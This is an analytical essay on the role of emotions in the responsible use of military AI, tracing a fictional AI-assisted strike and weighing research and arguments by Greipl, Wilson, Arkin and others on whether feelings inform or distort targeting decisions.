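# The Role of Emotions in Responsible Military AI

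## Emotions, targeting decisions and the AI used in them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose targets, plan strikes and guide weapons. Governments that adopt these systems promise to use them responsibly, meaning roughly that the systems will be lawful and reliable and that people will be accountable for what happens. Among those people, an analyst may fear missing an attack, a commander may still be angry about the last one, and either may feel guilty when a civilian dies. One old view is that such feelings corrupt decisions about killing and that armed forces should exclude them as far as possible. Another is that someone who feels nothing about a civilian's death has missed part of what the decision is about.

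### One strike, from sensor data to assessment

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional strike through six stages. A "kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Airwars, which documents civilian harm in war, released the piece in July 2026 with the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the AI industry. The two organisations say that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. They built it to show how errors pass down a chain, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It also says little about what its characters feel, though readers can easily infer much of it.

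Before the story opens, perhaps years earlier and in another country, the developer trained the models and helped decide what counts as suspicious. Developers may feel proud of a system that performs well or uneasy about its use, or they may feel nothing in particular about the people it will one day assess.

In the first stage, which concerns data, an army is watching a town from which its enemy has launched attacks. Algorithms compare satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Boredom is probably the most common feeling among the people watching the screens.

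Surveillance software then logs every phone that enters the area around the centre, dozens a day. The system intercepts and translates a text message from one of them, and the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst, whose job is to interpret such evidence, does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst is reasonably afraid, because if the translation is right, people on the analyst's own side may be about to die.

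At the identification stage, the system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. The evidence includes machine-translated social media posts, six phone calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, and three sightings near one of its bases. The analyst reviews only some of it before confirming the rating. Fear of being the person who failed to prevent an attack would explain this, as would relief at having a score to rely on.

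In the next stage, selection, command quickly signs off and sends a drone, whose software reports four "military-aged males", judged by size and gait, loading crates into trucks. The analyst urges a strike before the convoy leaves. The commander who has to decide may be angry about earlier attacks and is responsible for the troops who would suffer the next one. In a real headquarters, a legal adviser would tell the commander whether the law permits the strike. Airwars's scenario leaves the adviser out, and software has begun to do part of the adviser's job. Air Force Times reports that the American targeting system Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike. An adviser who doubts the draft may also dread being the one who delays the strike.

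Loading a vehicle is weak evidence of a threat. Before the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, officials watched a driver, Zemari Ahmadi, load his car "carefully" and "gingerly", and they counted this towards the decision to attack. He was collecting water as part of his ordinary work for an aid organisation, according to reporting that Airwars cites. People can make this mistake without AI, because someone who already expects a bomb can interpret careful loading as a sign of one.

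During the strike, an operator flies the drone or releases the weapon while recognition software continues to label what the camera shows. The operator may feel excitement or dread, and horror if a child walks into view.

In the last stage, assessment, AI now combines data from several sensors to estimate the damage, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but people still have to look at the evidence themselves. After the Kabul strike, officials who reviewed the footage quickly recognised that children were among the dead. Guilt, grief and shame belong to this stage more than to any other, but people need something specific to feel them about, and the records may not provide it. The US military says it has no way of knowing whether the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq was one of 85 in which it had used AI to find targets. The letter of condolence his family received,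 which Airwars obtained, does not mention how he died.

### Emotion, mood and stress

An emotion is a reaction to something that matters to a person. It combines an appraisal (a reading of what the event means), a feeling, bodily change and a tendency to act. The analyst who reads "launching soon" sees a danger, feels afraid, has a faster pulse and wants to act at once. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, lists much the same components but ties emotion to events relevant to survival. That is too narrow here, because people can feel guilty about a stranger's death that has no bearing on their own survival. Rage pushes people strongly towards action, while sadness often does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such differences have led some philosophers to doubt that emotions form a single natural kind.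 It is usually safer to ask about the effects of a particular emotion, such as fear or guilt, than about the effects of emotion in general.

Moods last longer than emotions and have no clear cause. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (Lane, 2026) bases this distinction on earlier work by Beedie and colleagues, who compared more than 100 academic definitions with the written answers of 106 ordinary people and found that both groups relied mainly on duration and cause. Intensity is a less reliable guide, because irritability built up over weeks of fatigue can be as strong as a burst of anger. The analyst's jolt at the text message is an emotion, while a bad temper in the fourth week of night shifts is a mood. Lane argues that emotions call for refocusing attention and moods for rest or a lighter workload. The argument is sensible, but Lane drew it from older work and did not test it on soldiers.

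Stress counts as an emotion in only one of its two common usages. *Affective health and countermeasures in long-duration space exploration*, a review about astronauts, classes it as a negative emotional state that comes from being unable to cope. *Effect of integrated yogic practices on positive and negative emotions*, a study of yoga, treats it as a relation between a person and surroundings that make demands on the person's capacity to cope. Distressing emotions can result when those demands are too great. The second usage suits targeting better. A three-minute limit and a missing translator are demands on the analyst whether the analyst feels frightened, angry or numb, and a commander can change them without knowing anyone's feelings.

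Psychologists also sort emotions by where they come from. An integral emotion arises from the matter being decided, such as dread at the likely death of civilians. An incidental emotion has another source but still affects the decision, such as grief over a friend killed last week. Lerner and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between investments, who may be afraid of losing money (integral) or of a speech due that afternoon (incidental). They regard only the first fear as a defensible input to the choice. An integral emotion can still mislead. People who are afraid of flying sometimes drive instead, though driving the same distance is more dangerous.

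The distinction between integral and incidental emotions is less clear in war than in investment. Suppose that rockets from Christo's town killed the analyst's friend. The analyst's grief and anger are relevant to how much it matters to stop the next rocket, but not to whether Christo fired the last one. The same feeling can therefore be integral to one question and incidental to another, and the analyst has to answer both within three minutes.

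### Moral emotions, empathy and compassion

*The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003) defines moral emotions as those linked to the interests or welfare of society, or of people other than the person who feels them. The clearest cases can arise from events in which the person has no stake, and they dispose the person to help others or uphold the social order. Fear ranks low because it mostly concerns oneself and one's family. Haidt treats the difference as one of degree, and calls his placement of the emotions highly speculative and the best guess of a Western researcher.

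Haidt groups the moral emotions into four families. The first, contempt, anger and disgust, condemns other people. A soldier who sees the aftermath of a massacre feels anger and wants the perpetrators to suffer for it. Contempt is cooler and leads people to treat others as beneath notice. Haidt observes that it also weakens compassion, which is serious when the contempt is for the population of an enemy town. The second family, shame, embarrassment and guilt, is directed at oneself. An analyst who feels guilty about a wrong identification thinks "I did a bad thing" and is inclined to confess and make amends, while one who feels ashamed thinks "I am bad at this" and is inclined to hide. The difference matters greatly to an armed force that depends on honest reports of its mistakes.

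The third family, which responds to the suffering of others, contains only compassion. A drone operator might feel it on seeing a wounded man crawl from a truck. The fourth family involves praise for others and contains gratitude and elevation. Infantry might feel gratitude towards the aircrew who got them out of an ambush. Elevation is the warm feeling of being moved by someone else's goodness. Troops might feel it, and want to be better themselves, when they hear of a medic who treated enemy wounded under fire.

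An emotion can be moral in this sense without being good. Haidt explicitly includes vengeance, even murderous vengeance, in our moral nature. People feel guilt and compassion most readily towards those close to them, but the person on a targeting screen is nearly always a stranger.

In everyday speech, people often say "empathy" when they mean compassion, but one can occur without the other. Empathy, in the broad sense, is sharing or understanding what another person feels, while compassion is being moved to relieve that person's suffering. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, uses "empathy" more narrowly, for sharing a feeling while knowing that it began in someone else. She treats understanding what others think and feel as a separate ability with its own brain network, and notes that in psychopathy this ability is intact but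 the sharing of feelings is reduced.

In a targeting cell, an analyst can understand or share the feelings of the person on the screen without feeling concern for that person. An analyst who understands how frightened a fugitive is can use that to predict where he will run. One who shares too much of the suffering shown on camera may develop what Singer calls empathic distress, in which another's pain becomes one's own burden and one wants to withdraw.

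### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in Airwars' story is a decision-support system, which gives assessments or recommendations to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, but a review cited in Schraagen's *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) found that states and international bodies have at least twelve definitions.

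Both kinds are in use in 2026. The best-known decision-support system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has worked with Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders can use the two together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, rank them by importance, and review damage reports afterwards. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate.

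Schraagen's examples of autonomous weapons, the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, are older and simpler. Both are automatic guns that defend ships at short range. They fit the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but they can run on conventional programming without AI. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, though its AI can influence a strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, insists that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports no sign that the military or Palantir wants to remove people from the chain altogether. But in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview from August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because people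 under time pressure approve what the machine recommends. This is a claim about how people behave, so it may be true in one headquarters and false in another. The distinction still matters for the study of emotion, because decision support leaves someone able to feel something about a particular target before the attack, whereas the last person to feel anything about an autonomous weapon's attack may be whoever switched it on, possibly before the target came into view.

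### Legal duties and human control

Three duties in the law of armed conflict apply whatever technology is used. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objects, combatants and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

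*Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts errors in American counterterrorism strikes into categories that match these duties fairly well, including misidentified targets, undetected civilians, civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release, and faulty assessments of proportionality. Of the three duties, proportionality leaves the most to judgement. The law gives no formula for weighing the destruction of a rocket launcher against harm to a family, so a person has to decide, and that person's feelings about each may affect the result.

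Many governments and campaigners want to secure that judgement by requiring meaningful human control, which means enough control to preserve human agency and moral responsibility in the use of force. How much is enough remains in dispute. The US Department of Defense prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that the law of war requires compliance and contains nothing about control. Human Rights Watch replies that nobody knows what level is appropriate, and that "control" rightly covers the physical act as well as the mental one. Schraagen, who reports this exchange, also cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's observation that many people exercise control at different stages, often before anyone activates a weapon. Planning an assault typically takes around 40 specialists, according to The Decoder. There may therefore be no single person who is in control or whose feelings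 count.

Official principles of responsible military AI deal more with the machine than with the people who use it. NATO's 2021 principles include lawfulness, accountability, explainability, traceability (being able to reconstruct how a system reached its result), reliability, the reduction of bias, and governability, which covers the ability to notice and stop unintended behaviour. The American principles are similar. None of these headings refers to the state of mind of the person who reads the output. Wolfgang Koch of the Fraunhofer research organisation and Florian Keisinger of Airbus Defence and Space, however, ask engineers to design automation that people are "mentally and emotionally able to master". Their work appears in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, which Schraagen edited with funding from the Dutch defence ministry. Their air defence demonstrator lets soldiers experience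 AI-assisted targeting, including some of its stress, before they face it in real operations. Other writers go further and want everyone from developer to commander to be emotionally involved, in the sense of feeling the moral weight of a decision.

The value of that proposal depends on which emotions it would bring in, because emotions can help or harm the responsible use of military AI, depending on who feels them and at which step. Fear may lead the analyst to send a warning in time, but it may also lead them to cut short the check that would have cleared Christo. Guilt might make a commander more careful about the next strike, or unable to order one that is justified. A developer who feels nothing may have done more to decide Christo's fate than either of them, by setting the threshold at seven instead of eight.

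## How emotions inform and distort moral judgement in war

### Emotion as noise and emotion as information

Regan and Mullaney, a law professor and a naval officer who teaches ethics, reject the common view that emotion leads combatants into wrongdoing and that ethics training should therefore weaken its influence. On that view, the facts of a strike and the rules that govern it already settle which decisions are acceptable, and fear or anger can only push a commander away from those decisions.

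Drawing on Aristotle, Regan and Mullaney argue that acting well involves responding with the appropriate emotion. On this view, emotion is part of how people see what matters. A commander who feels dread on learning that a family lives above the target has grasped the importance of a fact that a colleague might read in the same file and pass over.

Both views accept that emotions sometimes mislead people, but they disagree about what a commander would lose by having none. *Navigating mundane moral dilemmas* (Wahlers, Garrison and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that emotion is more than noise, because reducing it can make moral decisions worse. The paper reports two studies of everyday dilemmas, with 980 participants in total. In one study, participants told to reduce their negative emotions were more likely than a control group to choose unethically. Moral disengagement, which roughly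 means talking oneself out of one's own standards, statistically accounted for the effect. The negative emotions had apparently been holding people back. No lives were at stake in these dilemmas, so the size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown.

### Greipl's argument from the law of war

Opponents of autonomous weapons who value human feeling usually appeal to ethics. Greipl, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, wants an argument that works within the law itself. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict.) It has four steps:

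1. Lawyers treat the law of war as if it addressed a rational decision-maker without emotions.
2. Neuroscience and psychology show that people cannot decide rationally without emotions.
3. Rules such as proportionality require an evaluation that nobody can reduce to numbers.
4. Emotion is therefore essential to applying the law, and armed forces should strictly limit the use of AI in these decisions.

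The claim that lawyers assume an unemotional reasoner plausibly describes how they talk, but it is less convincing as a claim about the rules. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution concern what attackers must do, and none of them forbids attackers to feel anything. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, cites Kalmanovitz's observation that the standards for distinction and proportionality refer to reasonableness. A reasonable person can have emotions, and an officer can be reasonably afraid of a rocket launcher. If the rules never required an unemotional reasoner, the discovery that no such person exists shows that lawyers have misunderstood the law, but it doesn't change the law itself.

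Greipl's claim about neuroscience relies on Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had brain damage. Damasio's best-known case, from his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, is a man he called Elliot. Surgeons had removed a tumour and damaged frontal tissue from Elliot's brain. He still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he felt very little, even about his own misfortunes. He could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Damasio proposed that emotions normally mark some options as good or bad early on, partly through bodily sensations, so that a person doesn't have to weigh every option at length.

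Damasio and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Two of the four decks paid large prizes but lost the player more money over time. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and they learned to avoid the bad decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's did not sweat beforehand and kept choosing them.

This is good evidence that people make much worse practical decisions when they lose this part of the brain and most of their feelings with it. It is much weaker evidence about how emotions affect military commanders' decisions. The damage may have impaired more than emotion, for instance the ability to learn that a once profitable choice has turned bad. The patients were also deciding about their own money and careers, while a commander decides about other people's lives. Most importantly, a calm officer, unlike Elliot, has an undamaged brain. Research on Damasio's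 patients therefore can't establish whether a frightened or angry officer judges better than a calm one, which is what armed forces want to know.

A further difficulty is that Elliot could discuss moral dilemmas competently on paper, listing the options and their likely consequences, and then say he still wouldn't know what to do. His case therefore supports the claim that people need emotion to choose an option better than the claim that they need it to evaluate one, and Greipl's argument depends on the second claim. Evidence about human brains also doesn't show that every decision-maker needs emotion, since a chess program chooses between moves without any. Whether a program could apply the law of war is a separate question that studies of brain damage cannot settle.

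Greipl's claim about proportionality is her strongest, because the law does leave that weighing to judgement. But judgement doesn't have to rely on emotion. An examiner grades essays without a formula, and nobody thinks that this requires fear or compassion. Greipl also needs to show that emotions carry the values being weighed. Wilson quotes van Diggelen and colleagues, who say that emotions "intrinsically reflect the human's personal values". But personal values are an awkward basis for a law that is supposed to bind everyone equally. In *Performing when it matters*, a thesis on acute stress, 670 soldiers and civilians answered wartime dilemmas that traded some lives against others. Civilians were more likely than military participants to save a larger number of soldiers, and the military participants were more confident in their choices, though the overall difference between the groups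 narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in confidence does not show which group weighed the lives correctly.

Despite these objections, emotion can help a commander notice legally relevant facts, but the feeling is not itself a legal reason. In a later review, a commander could not justify calling off a strike by citing dread, but might be able to do so by pointing out that five people were upstairs. Greipl also hopes that AI could help people regulate their emotions under pressure, more through greater awareness than through suppression. The difference matters because software that simply calmed an officer down might have the effect that Wahlers and colleagues found.

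### Wilson's case for "rehumanization"

Wilson, a law lecturer, calls for the "rehumanization" of military decision-making. She means that people, emotions included, should remain the moral agents in decisions about force, with AI as their tool. She argues that emotions prompt empathy and caution, which restrain violence where the rules are hardest to apply, such as when fighters are hard to tell from civilians. Algorithms arguably cannot reproduce the deep inhibition that a combatant should feel about attacking a civilian. Replacing people would not make war more predictable either, since even experts often can't explain why an AI system produced a given result. Wilson also thinks that decisions about killing ought to be difficult, drawing on Morkevicius's view that awareness of life's fragility leads people to treat killing as morally serious.

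Wilson concedes that emotions can also lead to revenge killings and disobedience, and that people are capable of calculated cruelty. This weakens her argument more than she acknowledges, because the wish for revenge is as instinctive as empathy, and she offers no way to keep empathy without it. She supports her case mainly by quoting scholars and official bodies, and gives no data on how people in different emotional states made decisions. Her point about unexplained AI is a reason to distrust AI, but not a reason to trust an angry officer. It also applies poorly to ship-defence guns that run on conventional programming. The difficulty of making a decision is also a poor measure of its quality, because a commander can agonise for an hour and still choose the wrong man.

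Wilson's proposal is milder than her rhetoric, since she accepts military AI that extends human agency. Admiral Cooper, who promised that humans will make the final decisions, could probably agree. But the analyst who confirms Christo's rating in three minutes is also human, and Wilson doesn't say how much empathy or caution the analyst would need for the task to count as rehumanized.

### Experiments on emotion and military dilemmas

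Researchers have rarely tested these ideas on soldiers. In *Moral Forces: Interpreting Ethical Challenges in Military Operations*, de Graaff searched for empirical studies of moral judgement in the military from 1985 to 2013 and found 33, most of which approached it as a matter of thinking rather than feeling.

A Canadian experiment tested the noise view, that incidental emotion distorts moral choice. Vartanian and colleagues assigned 266 people to four groups, combining a positive or negative incidental emotion with a high or low mental load. Each person then faced two dilemmas drawn from the experiences of Canadian Armed Forces personnel, in which they could follow orders or help others in immediate need. The experiment detected no effect of emotion, mental load or their combination on people's choices. Choices did correlate with how people thought about the dilemmas, including how much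 they believed was at stake and how just the options seemed.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about emotion in war. If the groups were equal in size, each main comparison was between two groups of about 133 people. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance threshold and 80% power), an experiment of that size can detect a shift of roughly 17 percentage points in a choice that divides people evenly. It would usually miss a shift of five points, which could still lead to many deaths over thousands of strikes. Any emotion that researchers can ethically induce is also likely to be much milder than grief for a friend. Finally, the experiment varied only incidental emotion. Brown points out in *Morality Affecting Your Affect* that researchers have studied integral emotion far less, although it is the kind that Greipl and Wilson want to keep.

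Larger experiments with civilians also suggest that pressure changes moral choices less than one might expect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people answered dilemmas in which they could harm someone to save a greater number. Those who had to answer quickly chose to harm 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for those who had to wait, but the difference was not significant. A second experiment, with 311 people, found no significant effect of mental load. Load can still slow people down, however. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory that emotion and deliberation compete in moral judgement, describes an experiment in which participants took longer to approve of pushing a man off a bridge to save others when they also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. An analyst with a three-minute limit may run out of time well before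 pressure changes their values.

The evidence on feelings about the dilemma itself supports Regan and Mullaney more, though the study design is weaker. In *Choice processes and their post-decisional consequences in morally conflicting decisions*, Krosch, Figner and Weber (2012) gave 63 people two dilemmas based on the accounts of Canadian peacekeepers. Participants who said they had decided by feeling tended to choose the humanitarian option, while those who said they had decided analytically tended to choose the military one. Those who had used both methods and found that they favoured different options had more difficulty deciding and worried more afterwards. These findings depend on people's reports of their own thinking, and someone who chose to help may say they decided by feeling because of how the choice turned out.

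The humanitarian option isn't always the better one. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (Thompson, Granek and Vartanian, 2026) reviews a dilemma in which a commander must decide whether to let civilians fleeing shellfire into a military camp. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused. Participants considered refusal less just but expected it to cause less harm overall. Compassion for the fleeing civilians responds to a real danger, but it may overlook people whom the camp could no longer protect if it lost its neutrality.

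Thompson and colleagues also describe an experiment inside a training exercise for unarmed United Nations military observers. The trainees met role-players posing as a militia that was abusing civilians, and the researchers varied whether the militia's leader was angry or neutral. When the leader was angry, trainees tried harder to calm the situation, complied more and reported more empathy. They also thought worse of the militia, and the people who coded the recordings more often rated the trainees' behaviour as condescending, insulting or threatening. The leader's anger improved the trainees' conduct in some respects and worsened it in others, so the results are hard to reconcile with a general verdict for or against emotion.

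Anger doesn't always make soldiers aggressive. De Graaff and her colleagues interviewed 45 servicemen about moral challenges on deployment and coded their answers using Haidt's families of moral emotions. Anger, contempt and disgust at other people were the most common. These emotions statistically explained part of a link between clashes with local culture and relativism, the response that other people simply have different standards. A soldier disgusted by the way a villager punishes a child may therefore decide that it is none of his business. Interviews after the event can't establish that the disgust came first, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that moral anger leads people to protect victims.

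De Graaff also surveyed 325 serving personnel about two situations from deployments, one much graver than the other. They reported thinking less critically about the graver one. Those who had deployed more than once rated the situations as less intense than their colleagues did. She interprets this as a degree of numbing, although experience may simply have taught them what a grave situation looks like.

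Expecting to feel an emotion might also restrain people. Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, asked 73 Jewish Israeli students how much shame and guilt they would feel if an attempt to stop an attack harmed uninvolved civilians. A day or two later, the students read eight descriptions of possible attackers, most of them ambiguous, and decided whether someone should shoot to kill. Some expected to explain their answers to an interviewer, while the others knew they would remain anonymous. Among the anonymous students, those who expected more shame were more cautious. Expecting an interview made students who expected little shame more cautious but had no effect on those who expected a lot, perhaps because they were already imagining how a critic would judge them. Expected guilt made no difference.

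The result was less certain among 157 Israeli soldiers, who wrote about past debriefings instead of expecting an interview. The pattern was similar but not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and expected shame by itself did not predict caution. Even if the effect is real, it has a drawback, because ashamed people tend to hide their mistakes.

Stress seems to do much of its harm before people weigh their options. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, review evidence that people short of sleep are worse at recognising that a decision has a moral side. They also take longer to decide, though in at least one study their moral decisions were no worse. More generally, stress narrows attention, impairs short-term memory and gives emotions more influence. *Training for Heat-of-the-Moment Thinking* adds that anger and disgust can increase unethical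 behaviour, which is relevant to explaining war crimes. A tired analyst who could choose well between confirming Christo's rating and asking for a translator may still go wrong because asking for a translator never came to mind.

### One proportionality decision, made twice

Suppose an enemy crew has put a rocket launcher in the garage of a small apartment building. Its last ten volleys killed eight soldiers, or 0.8 per volley. The crew will probably fire twice more tonight and then move the launcher to open ground, where a strike would endanger no civilians. Waiting until then would lead to about 1.6 soldiers' deaths on average. A family of five lives upstairs. There is an even chance that they are at home, and if they are, a strike now would kill about four of them, so the expected number of civilian deaths is two. The next volley is probably an hour away, and a drone could watch the windows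 for twenty minutes before any strike.

Two expected civilian deaths are not excessive merely because two is larger than 1.6, and military advantage isn't measured only in lives. But the estimate of two is an average of two very different situations, one in which nobody upstairs dies and one in which about four people do.

In the first case, the commander feels dread about the family, an integral emotion. The dread keeps the commander's attention on the weakest fact in the file, whether anyone is at home, and makes the commander likely to send the drone to look, which helps to meet the duty of precaution. But it also obscures the danger to the soldiers, because the commander can picture the family but doesn't yet know which soldiers the next volley will kill. Dread can make an even chance that the family is at home feel like a certainty, and it can make waiting seem harmless when the expected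 loss is 1.6 lives.

Suppose the same commander reads the same file the day after a roadside bomb, laid by a different enemy unit, killed two of the commander's soldiers. The anger is incidental to this strike. It may still help by keeping the danger to the troops vivid, so that the commander doesn't treat waiting as the safe choice. But the file already included that danger, at 0.8 deaths per volley, and the bomb doesn't raise the figure. The anger does more to distort the commander's judgement than to inform it. Punishing the crew can feel like part of the military advantage, which it isn't. The family can look like accomplices for living above the garage, although nothing in the file suggests that they had a choice. Watching for twenty minutes can seem like a favour to the enemy, and the commander may strike on an even chance when watching could have resolved the uncertainty.

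The commander can test either feeling by checking whether it changes with the facts. If the drone shows all five members of the family driving away, the expected civilian toll falls almost to zero, and dread caused by the danger to them should ease too. A commander who still can't give the order is no longer responding to anything in the building. If the drone shows children at an upstairs window, the expected toll rises to about four, and the case for waiting becomes much stronger. An angry commander who remains just as eager to strike is acting on anger about yesterday's bomb and ignoring the new risk to the children.

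## Would machines without emotions fight more humanely?

An army that worries about angry commanders can train them better, or it can give some of their decisions to machines that cannot be angry. The best-known case for the machines comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He doesn't expect autonomous weapons to be perfectly ethical, but he is convinced that they can behave better than soldiers and that fewer civilians would die as a result. His argument has four premises and a conclusion, though he takes the fourth premise for granted:

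1. Fear, anger and revenge cause a substantial share of battlefield crimes.
2. Machines lack these emotions.
3. Machines can come to apply the law of war at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Nothing of comparable moral worth disappears along with the emotions.
5. Such machines would therefore fight more humanely than soldiers.

Arkin also lists advantages that have less to do with emotion. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It could carry better sensors than a soldier has and record crimes committed by the troops beside it. Some of these advantages don't require autonomy. A remotely piloted drone also has no crew on board to protect, and a camera can record crimes without being part of an autonomous weapon.

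Arkin described his laboratory's work as very preliminary and listed distinguishing combatants from civilians as one of the problems still to solve. The same research led him to try to program a substitute for guilt.

### Anger and misconduct in Iraq

Arkin supports the first premise mainly with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, dated November 2006. It was the fourth in a series on mental health and the first to include questions about ethics. The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, which in Arkin's summary meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. But so were soldiers who had seen a lot of combat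 and those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

A rough calculation shows how much of this mistreatment could be due to anger. Suppose that a third of the troops are very angry and mistreat civilians at twice the rate of the others. If the overall rate is 10%, the rate is 15% among the angry and 7.5% among the rest. If anger caused the whole difference, removing it would lower the overall rate from 10% to 7.5%, a reduction of a quarter. Even if every soldier were very angry, removing the anger would only halve the rate.

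The real effect of anger could be smaller, because heavy fighting both makes soldiers angry and gives them more opportunities to mistreat people. The effect could also be different for murder, since these questions were about hitting people and damaging property. Soldiers also have a reason to under-report their own misconduct.

Other answers suggest causes of mistreatment that would remain in a calmer army. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear they must not mistreat civilians. People can hold such views without being angry, and unclear instructions are a failure of leadership. Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge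 and frustration, but also poor training, ambiguous orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

Crimes are also only part of the harm that civilians suffer. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of those in Afghanistan. Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, also collects evidence on how fear contributes to such mistakes. In one experiment, anxious police officers made the wrong decision about whether to shoot nearly 20% of the time, almost twice as often as calmer officers. In another, high anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20% to 40%. Arkin's first premise is more convincing if it covers mistakes made out of fear as well as crimes committed in anger.

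Armies may be able to reduce misconduct without removing the soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011) evaluated a training programme for an American infantry brigade in Iraq. Seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment, leaders showed their troops film clips and discussed them. Before the training, 13.6% of a sample of soldiers reported having damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0% of another sample afterwards. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

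The programme may not explain all of the improvement. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who have just had an ethics lesson may be less willing to admit misconduct. Violence in Iraq was also falling at the time, which matters because Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical behaviour better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it after they accounted for combat.

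Heller doubts that armies can train bias and emotion out of soldiers, and he cites evidence that telling people to suppress their feelings doesn't work. The Iraq programme suggests that armies may not have to, because a soldier who is as angry as before can still know that kicking a prisoner is forbidden and that the soldier next to him will report it.

### Killing without passion

Few people dispute that today's weapons lack emotions, but atrocities don't always come from anger. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, describe a long history of cold and systematic killing. During the Second Boer War, British forces organised their drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and they cleared women and children from the land. The SS sorted concentration camp prisoners with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders measured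 progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave their troops a reason to count any dead villager as an enemy. An intelligence source said that people tracking a target in the American drone programme eventually stopped using his name.

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how people lose their inhibitions about violence. They stress that their interest is in this process and that they don't consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide. In Kelman's account, when a legitimate authority approves the killing, those who carry it out feel less need to judge it for themselves. Routine leaves fewer decisions at which a doubt could arise. Once people stop seeing the victims as human, their ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to make all of this worse, because operators tend to defer to software,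 each person handles only a fragment of the task, and the targets appear as patterns in data.

This history shows that an army can be calm and still be merciless. It doesn't show that machines would be crueller than soldiers, since humans did all of this killing despite their capacity for compassion. Hatred also played a part in several of these cases, most obviously the Nazi one. But if Kelman is right, the organisers of mass killing had to overcome the compassion and guilt of the people they employed, and they would have less of both to overcome if they used machines.

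Dawes (2022) makes a related argument in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, written for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns to limit the harm done by weapons. After the Holocaust, researchers looked for personality traits that distinguished the perpetrators, but found that millions of harmless people had the same traits. Dawes, who has interviewed Japanese war criminals from the Second World War, says that they too began as ordinary people and that their training led them into violence by small steps. He concludes that atrocities generally come from systems. An autonomous weapon is a product of the same kind of system, and people with bad intentions can program or reprogram it.

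Several philosophers have argued that a machine would obey orders to commit atrocities, where a soldier might refuse. Heller replies that engineers could build in a ban on attacking anyone the machine identifies as a civilian, and that Arkin has proposed requiring two keys to change such rules. He adds that soldiers probably carry out illegal orders far more often than they disobey them, given how many civilians soldiers deliberately kill. That inference is weaker than it looks, because refusals, unlike massacres, often leave no trace. Requiring two keys might well stop a rogue officer in an army that wants to obey the law, but it wouldn't stop a government that planned the massacre, since that government would hold both keys.

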